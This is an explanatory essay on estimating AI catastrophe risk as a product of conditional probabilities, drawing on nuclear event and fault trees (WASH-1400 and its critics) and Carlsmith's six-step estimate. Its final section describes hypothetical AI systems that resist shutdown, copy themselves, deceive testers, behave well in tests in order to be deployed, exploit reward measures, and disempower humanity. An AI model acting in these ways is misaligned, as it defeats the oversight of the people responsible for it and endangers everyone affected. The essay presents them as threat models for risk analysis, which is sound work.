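# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe step by step

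## Multiplying conditional probabilities

One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is to split the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The alternative is a direct estimate, a single probability for the final outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists direct estimates by well-known AI researchers that run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Such different estimates are hard to argue about because the numbers alone don't show where the researchers disagree. Splitting the outcome into steps is one way to locate the disagreement.

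A chain of four steps could lead to AI catastrophe. First, developers build AI agents (systems that make and carry out plans) capable enough to affect the whole world. Second, the agents are misaligned, meaning they pursue objectives their designers did not intend. Third, somebody deploys them anyway. Fourth, the deployed agents disempower humanity.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers build capable agents. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the agents are misaligned. If misaligned agents exist, there is a 60% chance that somebody deploys them, and if somebody does, there is a 25% chance that the agents disempower humanity. The probability that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6%. Out of a thousand possible futures, capable agents appear in 800, misaligned ones in 400, and deployed misaligned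 ones in 240, and humanity loses control in 60.

Most chains of this kind end in an existential catastrophe, which is a broader notion than human extinction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In practice the term also covers events that drastically reduce that potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone would be too narrow. A war or pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level with no advanced civilisation ever re-emerging, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, and people who worry about extinction tend to worry about these outcomes for similar reasons. A 5% chance of existential catastrophe is therefore a different forecast from a 5% chance of extinction. The definition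 also affects the chain, because someone could accept all four steps above and still doubt that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, whose estimate multiplies six steps, makes that last inference a separate step.

### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on the definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that A happens:

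P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). To bring in a third event, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The left-hand side is the joint probability, the probability that all the events happen. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the rule this way and pictures it as a tree. Each event is a fork, and the probability of reaching the tip of a branch is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The rule extends to any number of events in the same way, and each new factor is the probability of one more event given *all* the events before it. The 25% at the end of the invented chain is therefore the probability of disempowerment given that developers have built capable agents, the agents are misaligned, and somebody has deployed them.

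This is a theorem, so it holds even if the steps depend on each other, the world is complicated, or the future doesn't resemble the past. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a two-step product of this kind as "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof". If a chain gives a bad answer, either some of the numbers are wrong, somebody has estimated a step without properly assuming the earlier ones, or the steps are a poor choice for the outcome in question.

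Mathematically, the steps can go in any order. P(A and B) also equals P(B) × P(A|B), so a forecaster could begin with disempowerment and work backwards. Forecasters usually follow the order of events because people find it easier to judge what happens next, given what has already happened. Multiplying conditional probabilities is useful in practice only when they are easier to judge than the joint probability.

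### Conditional and unconditional probabilities

A common mistake is to use P(B) where the rule requires P(B|A). *Multiplication rule*, a page from an online probability textbook, calculates the chance that the first two cards from a shuffled deck are both hearts. The first is a heart with probability 13/52. If it is, 12 hearts remain among 51 cards, so the joint probability is 13/52 × 12/51, or about 5.9%. Ignoring the first draw when calculating the second probability would give 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%, which is only slightly too high.

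Using an overall probability in place of a conditional one can cause a serious error when the events are more strongly correlated. Take another hundred invented futures, and suppose that 40 of them contain a misaligned agent. Developers cut safety testing short in 30 of those 40 futures, but in only 10 of the other 60. The probability of both a misaligned agent and shortened testing is therefore 30 out of 100, which matches the chain rule's 40% × 75% = 30%. But developers cut testing short in 40 of the 100 futures overall, so a forecaster who uses that overall rate will multiply 40% by 40% and get 16%, little more than half the right answer.

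Ignoring the dependence between steps made the estimate too high for the cards and too low for the agents. Drawing one heart makes the next less likely, but misalignment and hurried testing tend to occur together, perhaps because something such as a race between companies causes both. Many steps in arguments about AI catastrophe look more like the second example. Carlsmith warns that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because it may be hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier premises were true. A probability labelled "given the previous steps" may therefore not fully take those steps into account.

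### Catastrophes outside the chain

The 6% in the invented example is the probability that all four steps happen. It is not the probability of catastrophe. In the remaining 940 futures at least one step fails, but nothing in the arithmetic makes those futures safe. Suppose that in 20 of the 200 futures without capable agents, a government uses simpler AI tools to make its tyranny permanent. The total is then 80 futures in a thousand, or 8%. In general:

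P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through the chain) + P(catastrophe some other way)

The second term can't be negative, so the product of a chain is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome.

Sienicki and Sienicki keep the second term. Their first term covers futures in which AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe and humanity fails to avoid permanent loss. The second allows for the possibility that people might gradually lose control of their future without such a catastrophe, as institutions hand over more and more authority. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

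Carlsmith says that his product is a lower bound, even on the narrow class of catastrophes he studies, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. His chain leaves out, for example, cases in which somebody builds the relevant systems out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives, or deploys a dangerous system by accident rather than because it looks attractive. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for cases like these. He does not include other kinds of catastrophe, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

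The product is a lower bound only for someone who accepts every factor in it. If the chance of disempowerment at the last step of the invented chain is really 5% and not 25%, the product falls to 1.2%, and the earlier 6% was not a valid lower bound. Omitting routes makes the product lower than the true total, while inflating factors makes the product too high, and there is no general reason for these errors to cancel.

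### AND and OR

The steps in a chain are joined by AND, because the final outcome requires all of them. Separate routes to the same outcome are joined by OR, since any one is enough. How to calculate the OR probability depends on how the routes are related.

If two routes cannot both occur, their probabilities add. Growiec and Prettner use this in a small tree of their own. Transformative AI, which they define as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. From there they see two ways to "doom", by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The AI may be misaligned from the start (p₃). Or it may start out well aligned but be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄). No system can be both misaligned and aligned at the start, so:

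P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four probabilities at 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Counting only the first route would miss a third of the risk in the model.

If two routes can both occur and are independent, the easiest method is to find the chance that neither does and subtract it from one. For routes with probabilities p and q:

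P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the invented 6% chain is one route to catastrophe and a second, independent route has a 10% chance, the probability of at least one happening is 1 − 0.94 × 0.90 = 15.4%. This is slightly less than the sum, 16%, because both happen in some futures. If the routes are not independent, the formula fails and the probability can be anywhere from 10% (if the less likely route occurs only when the more likely one does) to 16% (if they never occur together).

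Small probabilities add up quickly when there are many routes to catastrophe. In a 1974 passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman noted that a nuclear reactor malfunctions if any essential component fails, so with many components the chance of a malfunction can be high even when each is very reliable. If 20 components each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 64%.

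### How products shrink

Joining events with AND has the opposite effect. *Multiplication rule* illustrates this by solving the birthday problem as a chain of conditional probabilities. If thirty people are considered one at a time, each person after the first has at least a 92% chance of having a different birthday from everyone before them, given that the earlier birthdays all differ. Multiplying these 29 probabilities gives about a 29% chance that all thirty birthdays differ. The full sequence is therefore unlikely even though each step is very likely, and there is about a 71% chance that at least two of the thirty share a birthday.

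With the same probability at each step, the products come out as follows:

| Probability at each step | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

If a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 90% probability, every step seems very likely, but the product is only about one in three. At 50% a step, which many people would say to mean they have no idea, the product is about one in a thousand. Modest errors also compound. If the right figure for each of ten steps is 80% and a forecaster says 70%, the product is under 3% when it should be almost 11%.

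Dividing the path to an outcome into more steps does not change the outcome's probability. If a single step with a probability of 49% is split into two equally likely parts, each part must get 70%, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is split into four, each must get about 84%. The product stays the same only if the forecaster raises the numbers as the steps get finer. If the forecaster keeps giving 60% or 70% out of habit, the product shrinks with each added step. This is the core of the objection that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

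### What people want from a chain

Carlsmith prefers a chain of premises to a direct estimate despite these hazards, because a direct forecast, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things the conclusion requires. Someone who pictures an AI takeover and says "30%" may never have asked why anyone would deploy the system, which a chain would make them consider.

He also gives numbers because he thinks they make disagreement more productive than phrases like "significant risk" do. Growiec and Prettner's tree shows why separate steps help with this. They get a final probability of about 19% when every step is set to 50%. They also get about 20% when transformative AI is certain to arrive, takeover and misalignment each have a 30% chance, and an initially aligned system has a 50% chance of being unable to correct its goals. Two people with those views would roughly agree on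 the final probability but disagree about nearly everything that leads to it, including how far the economy is likely to change.

A chain also shows where new evidence could change the total. In the invented example, proof that developers will build capable agents would raise the first step from 80% to 100% and the product from 6% to 7.5%. Proof that deployed misaligned agents would succeed in disempowering humanity would raise the last step from 25% to 100% and the product to 24%. A forecaster with a year for research should probably spend it on the last step, if evidence about that step is available. Evidence for one step may barely change the estimate for another. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, research on badly specified objectives can establish particular ways for a system to fail, but it does not by itself establish a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Such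 research might justify raising the 50% for misalignment without changing the 25% for the last step.

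## Event trees and fault trees in nuclear risk assessment

In the early 1970s, American nuclear engineers wanted to know how likely a commercial power reactor was to melt down. None had ever done so, so they had no accident rate to look up. But they knew roughly how often pumps, valves and pipes fail, so they described a meltdown as a combination of these smaller failures and calculated its probability from the failure rates of the parts. They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward from a starting event, through the successes and failures of the safety systems, to the possible outcomes. A fault tree runs backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

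### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split uranium atoms are radioactive. If water does not carry this heat away, the fuel melts. A plant therefore has an emergency cooling system in case the ordinary one fails, and a nearly leaktight containment building around the reactor.

In a hypothetical plant, a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The break is the initiating event, and the event tree forks after it. If emergency cooling works, the core survives and the path ends. If it fails, the core melts, and the containment then either holds or leaks. In this example, emergency cooling fails in 11 out of a million breaks, and the containment leaks in one melt out of ten. The frequency of a core melt is then 0.01 × 0.000011, or about one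 in nine million per reactor-year, and the frequency of a melt with a leak is about one in 91 million per reactor-year.

Each path through an event tree starts with the frequency of an initial event, which the analyst multiplies by the conditional probability of each later step. The analyst draws a separate tree for each initial event, such as a loss of power from the grid or an earthquake, and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a melted core.

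As in any chain of steps, each fork in an event tree needs the probability of failure given the path so far. Suppose the containment survives a melt only if water sprays cool it, the sprays fail once in 100 ordinary tests, and they draw on the same pumps as emergency cooling. If the core melted because those pumps failed, the sprays will fail too. The probability at that fork is therefore 1, and using 1/100 would make a release of radioactivity by this path look 100 times less likely than it is.

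### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The figure of 11 in a million comes from a fault tree, because the emergency cooling system as a whole may never have failed in service, which would leave no record of failures to estimate from. Suppose the system has two identical pumps, A and B, that deliver water through a single valve, and either pump alone supplies enough. Cooling fails if the valve stays shut OR if pump A fails AND pump B fails. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the valve once in 100,000.

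A cut set is any combination of component failures that brings down the system. "The valve stays shut and pump A fails" is a cut set, but the pump is irrelevant to it, since the valve would be enough. In a minimal cut set every failure is necessary. This system has two of them: the valve alone, and the two pumps together. If the pumps fail independently, the probabilities are 10 in a million for the valve and 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, for the pumps. The sum is 11 in a million. (With numbers this small, the overlap between the two is negligible.)

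The cut sets also show an engineer where to spend money. The valve accounts for ten elevenths of the failures, so adding a second valve alongside it would prevent most of them, while adding a third pump would hardly change the total.

### Pumps that fail together

The one-in-a-million estimate for both pumps failing is almost certainly too low. The pumps may share a manufacturing defect, a flood may disable both if they are in the same room, or a technician may leave both switched off after a test. Engineers call these common-cause failures (or, in older documents, common-mode failures).

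The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for them. It splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A share β of its failures comes from causes that disable its twin as well, and the rest are independent. For two components:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q at one in 1,000 and β at 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about one in 10,000. That is about a hundred times the figure for independent pumps. The chain rule gives the same answer, since pump A fails once in 1,000 demands and, if it has failed, pump B fails about one time in ten.

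| How emergency cooling fails | Independent pumps | Beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps, separate causes | 1 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Both pumps, shared cause | 0 | 100 in a million |
| Valve stays shut | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Total | 11 in a million | 111 in a million |

The core-melt frequency rises tenfold, to about one in 900,000 per reactor-year, and the engineer should now worry about the pumps rather than the valve. Adding more copies of the same pump won't help much. Three independent pumps would all fail once in a billion demands, but the simplest form of the model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, so the probability that all three fail stays near one in 10,000. A pump of a different design, in another room and on another power supply, might help more. The model's weak point is β, which analysts often have to estimate from only a few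 joint failures because such failures are rare.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before anyone drew such trees for a whole reactor, officials estimated the probability of an accident directly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that an accident in which emergency cooling and containment both failed could kill 3,400 people. Based on a poll of experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

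The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They took the method from the Defense Department and NASA. It had a poor reputation because earlier attempts had generally produced failure probabilities so small that they contradicted common experience, as one would expect when analysts multiply probabilities as though all failures were independent.

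Rasmussen's team tried to avoid this. If the failure of one system would disable others, they set the failure probability of those others to 1. This replaced a product of small probabilities with a single small probability, and often raised the estimated probability of an accident significantly. They also counted mistakes by operators and maintenance crews as well as hardware failures, and in a number of systems these mistakes contributed most to the probability of failure.

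Reactors had not run long enough to provide failure rates for most components, so the team took rates from industries such as fossil-fuel power and chemical processing. Most of these rates were uncertain by a factor of three to ten in either direction. To work out how uncertain this made the failure probabilities of whole systems, the team used a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer draws a value for each component from its range, calculates the probability that the system fails, and repeats this many times.

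The final estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way, giving a range of one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. At the central estimate, the hundred reactors the country expected to have by about 1980 would together have a one in 200 chance of a melt each year.

The analysis estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody in the short term. It gave its worst case, 3,300 early deaths, a probability of about one in a billion, a thousand times lower than the experts polled in 1957 had given an accident of similar size. The comparison is loose because the two studies assumed different plants and conditions, but it shows how far a poll of experts and a step-by-step estimate can differ when there are no accidents to check either against.

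The executive summary compared reactor risks with those of air travel, hurricanes and meteorites, and the comparison made reactors look very safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the summary stated its very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

### The review of 1978

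Strong criticism of the study led the commission to set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of Rasmussen's work. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group backed the method and recommended that the commission use it more widely. They rejected the claim that the trees were fundamentally flawed, since a tree is only a way of writing down logic. But they were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much.

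One calculation particularly annoyed Lewis and colleagues. Control rods stop the chain reaction, and Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods are independent, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one in every hundred rod failures also involves the other two rods (in effect a beta of 0.01), all three fail one time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these probabilities, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues called the one-in-a-trillion figure absurd and saw no reason to choose this particular midpoint. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the team's answer.

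Operating experience could help estimate the failure rate. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole rapid-shutdown system out of action. The commission's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of operation. Lewis and colleagues used the staff's figures to estimate that the system would fail about six of every 100,000 times it was called on, four to five times the rate in WASH-1400.

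The trees also simplified the physical system. A fork in a tree usually has two branches, but a valve can leak instead of being fully open or closed, and fires vary in size. Rasmussen's team studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many of the others lacked it.

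The reviewers could not tell from this whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. They thought the study had probably given too little weight to common causes of failure, which would make the figure too low. But regulators' habitual caution had influenced the choice of uncertain numbers, and the trees made little allowance for operators improvising their way out of trouble, both of which would make it too high. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right without there being any way to measure it, and Lewis said that was exactly right.

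Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the average core-melt frequency in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high, and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. The company was not a neutral judge, since it had helped to quantify the original trees, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry's safety record, has argued that risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience shows, which would make their risk estimates too low. There was much more agreement that WASH-1400 had claimed too much precision than about whether its estimates were too high or too low.

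### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues describe it as the most serious accident at a commercial American reactor up to their time of writing. The plant had several safety systems meant to back each other up, and rules required their cables to run separately so that no single fire could disable them all. The plant did not comply, and the fire disabled a variety of systems that should have been independent.

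The reactor needed its relief valves to keep the pressure low. Seven of the eleven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only source of fresh water was then a small pump meant for a different job and too weak for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

Rasmussen's team calculated afterwards that such a fire had a one in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. They treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event that could have happened at any time, and found a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner than it did. But the failure was not random, because the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and the tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and concluding that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles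 on the next tank.

The risk from fire depends heavily on that one in 300. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years, so a crude estimate is one such fire in 200 reactor-years. Multiplying by one in 300 gives one fire-induced melt in 60,000 reactor-years, which would raise WASH-1400's total melt frequency by a third. If the chance of a melt after such a fire were one in 30, fires alone would cause a melt every 6,000 reactor-years, and the total would more than quadruple. Yet a reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to begin.

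### Sequences nobody listed

Completeness uncertainty is the doubt about whether a tree leaves out anything important. Better failure rates don't reduce it, because a route that nobody has drawn has no failure rate to improve. (Experiments discussed later in connection with splitting questions suggest that people looking at a fault tree barely notice when whole branches are missing.)

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed anything that would significantly change the total. Its argument rested on the physics of the plant as well as on a careful search. The engineers knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was. A large amount could escape only if the fuel melted, and they understood how fuel melts. Any accident that released a large amount, including one that nobody had thought of, therefore had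 to involve melted fuel. This meant they could search backward from melted fuel to its possible causes, as well as forward from each fault.

Lewis and colleagues replied that no tree can be mathematically complete, and that the practical task is to show that the omissions add little. They saw a gap in how the team had screened thousands of sequences, discarding those that looked too improbable to matter. A sequence may look improbable because it requires several seemingly independent failures, but a common cause, such as a fire or an earthquake, can produce all of them at once. The team might therefore have discarded sequences that such an event would make likely.

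The reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, while others were reassured by the operating record. If unlisted sequences made accidents ten times more likely than the study's estimate, early warnings of those sequences should have started to appear in several hundred reactor-years, and none had, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. They concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the total by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, dissented, doubting that anyone could add up the known and unknown routes to an accident in such a complex machine and be highly confident that the total was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

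### The estimates and the accident record

When the reviewers finished in September 1978, operating experience could set only an upper limit on the probability of a core melt. Several hundred reactor-years without a melt were consistent with a probability of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, but also with one in 1,000. In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

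Suppose that American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, a round number on the high side. If the true frequency was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt was 2.5%. At the pessimistic end of the stated range, one in 4,000, it was about 12%. The accident was therefore evidence for a higher frequency, but one event is too little data to estimate how much higher.

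Immediately after the accident at Three Mile Island, critics of WASH-1400 had the stronger argument. Two years earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) had challenged the government's use of the study as proof of safety. Von Hippel's dissent looked prescient too. But the study's defenders also had a case, because its trees had identified the right kind of accident, whether or not its probability estimate was sound. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, water escaped much as it would through a small broken pipe, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this.

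The estimate fits the longer record better. American plants have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. The expected number of melts over that time is 0.25 at a frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year and 1.25 at one in 4,000, so the record fits the top of the stated range better than the middle, though it does not rule out the middle. But the plants have changed, and Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000 because it expected later plants to be safer. There may have been no melts since 1979 because engineers and regulators fixed the plants, so the longer record may not show that the estimate was right for the plants of 1975.

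Whether the worldwide record fits the study's estimate depends on what one counts. Reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, over which the study's central figure implies one core melt. Five cores melted in the three best-known accidents, with one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Five independent melts would be strong evidence against the estimate, but the three at Fukushima had a common cause, a tsunami that flooded the plant's backup power. Counting accidents instead of cores gives three. Leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design unlike the two reactors that Rasmussen's team analysed, gives two, which is unremarkable when the prediction is one. A critic can reply that nobody should exclude an accident after the fact for being unusual, since unusual accidents are the ones that trees are most likely to miss.

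### What the method relied on

Anyone who wants to apply these trees to AI needs to know that they were usable for reactors because engineers had drawings showing which pump fed which pipe, and because a reactor built to a given design changes little from year to year. When plants departed from their drawings, as Browns Ferry did with its cables, the trees described a safer plant than the one in operation.

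The WASH-1400 team also had data on individual parts. No commercial core had melted, but thousands of pumps and valves had failed, in reactors and elsewhere. Where it lacked data, the team used expert judgment. These judgments concerned single steps in familiar machinery, and nobody had to guess the probability of a core melt directly. In their review, Lewis and colleagues defended the use of judgment by pointing to horse racing, where the odds set by experienced people match the results remarkably well over time. The reviewers were much less comfortable with judgments about events no one had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core.

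Near misses gave engineers a way to check their estimates for a chain of failures before it ended in an accident. Lewis and colleagues imagine an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100. In a million trials, one would expect a single accident, but also 10,000 occurrences of the first failure and 100 of the first two together. Engineers who record these partial failures can learn from them long before the accident happens, and can see whether the second failure follows the first more often than the expected one time in 100.

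Finally, regulators and designers could act on the trees and then revise them. The largest contributor to core melt in one of the two reactors was a problem with a check valve, which the affected plants had already dealt with by 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out to update and extend WASH-1400 with NUREG-1150, a later study of five plants, and in 1989 it convened outside experts to examine the study's methods and conclusions. This addressed an old complaint, since the Lewis review had found that Rasmussen's staff sometimes ignored or evaded good criticism. Designers now use the trees before a plant is built, and EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety case for a new British reactor, describes engineers using them to adjust the plant's systems.

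Lewis and colleagues also thought that analysts who lack data should still draw the tree, because it shows how an accident could unfold. They thought these analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and feel no pressure to give more than a rough bound for what they cannot quantify.

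## Carlsmith's six-step estimate

Carlsmith estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from humanity without anyone intending it. He chose 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live until then. He made the report public in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Unlike the nuclear engineers, he had no failure records to draw on, so all six of his probabilities are judgments. He calls them subjective and unstable, and says readers should hold them very lightly.

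### The systems he has in mind

The six steps are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict roughly the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings.

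AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but doesn't qualify, because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it is using the plan to achieve something. But several programs that don't qualify separately might qualify together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The combined system is trying to raise earnings, even though no single program in it is.

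An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent, or even match humans at most tasks. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold and accepts that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

Misaligned behaviour comes from a system's objectives, not from incompetence. It is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith's concern is misaligned power-seeking, such as a system resisting shutdown, copying itself without authorisation or deceiving the people who test it. A program that controls a power grid and wrongly favours one town during storms is misaligned, but it would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to get better at favouring that town. He expects misaligned systems to seek power because power helps with almost any objective, an idea called instrumental convergence.

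### The six probabilities

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
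| Power-seeking: deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%.

Of the six steps, Carlsmith argues least for feasibility. His 65% estimate rests partly on work at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra in which the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 was above 65%. Forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a 54% chance of AI matching humans by 2040. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066. They gave only a 3% or 10% chance of the full automation of labour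 by the same year. Carlsmith doesn't think these survey numbers deserve much weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% seemed strangely confident to him.

Carlsmith's 80% for incentives comes mainly from how useful planning and strategic awareness would be in work such as running a company or a research programme. He uses "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables uses flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might end up with APS systems because the best available training methods produce them. The other 20% covers the possibility that specialised programs do most of the work without adding up to an APS system. Carlsmith thinks past claims that an AI would need some human ability to do a task have a poor record.

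Carlsmith is most torn about alignment difficulty. He expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that would avoid seeking power improperly in every physically possible situation. Developers train systems on measures that only approximate what they want, and systems learn to exploit the gap. One system rewarded for hitting green blocks during a boat race learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects for good behaviour, whatever objective produces it. If every exit in the training mazes has a green arrow beside it, a program may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then follow the arrow in a new maze where the exit is somewhere else.

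But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will meet. Developers can limit its abilities, monitor it, and penalise any power-seeking they notice during training, and Carlsmith thinks this might help a lot. The premise also requires that the dangerous systems look attractive to deploy, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many of them. For these reasons, his estimate is no higher than 40%.

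Carlsmith gives two reasons for not putting this probability lower. A system might behave well in tests in order to get deployed, or it might be so useful that people knowingly take the risk. He compares such a system to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even people who suspected that the chimps might one day seize power would find it hard to keep them in the laboratory during a pandemic.

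He gives power-seeking 65% because, if alignment is that hard and the incentives are that strong, he thinks somebody will probably deploy such systems and they will probably do enormous damage. The least responsible developers would go first and others would feel pressure to follow, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. The trillion dollars (at 2021 prices) is the combined damage from all the systems. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, but far less than the $16 trillion that one estimate gives for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. He leaves the remaining 35% because smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, might alert people in time, the systems might be too limited to do so much harm, and almost everyone has strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large.

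Carlsmith gives disempowerment a 40% probability because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. A system seeking power would need computers, money, and machines or people to do physical work, and it would face defenders with AI of their own. One frightening failure might also lead governments to ban whole classes of system, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. But he thinks the outlook is dire if the world has already failed to prevent that much damage. AI might improve too fast for anyone to respond, or safe methods might put careful developers at such a disadvantage that they fall behind. Humanity could lose power without any single AI becoming all-powerful, just as chimpanzees are powerless today even though no one person or institution rules the world.

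Carlsmith gives the last step a probability of 95% and admits that he hasn't thought about it much. The step could fail if AI systems made something good of the future without us. All sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the right values, though he is sceptical of this, or the AI systems might themselves live happy lives. Carlsmith accepts that humanity might one day be right to share power with AI, but he wants that to be humanity's choice.

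### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith's low-end figures for the premises multiply to about 1%, and his high-end figures to about 40%. Opinions don't have to be extreme to produce that range. His original six probabilities multiply to the same result as using 61% at every step, while 46% at every step gives about 1% and 86% gives about 40%.

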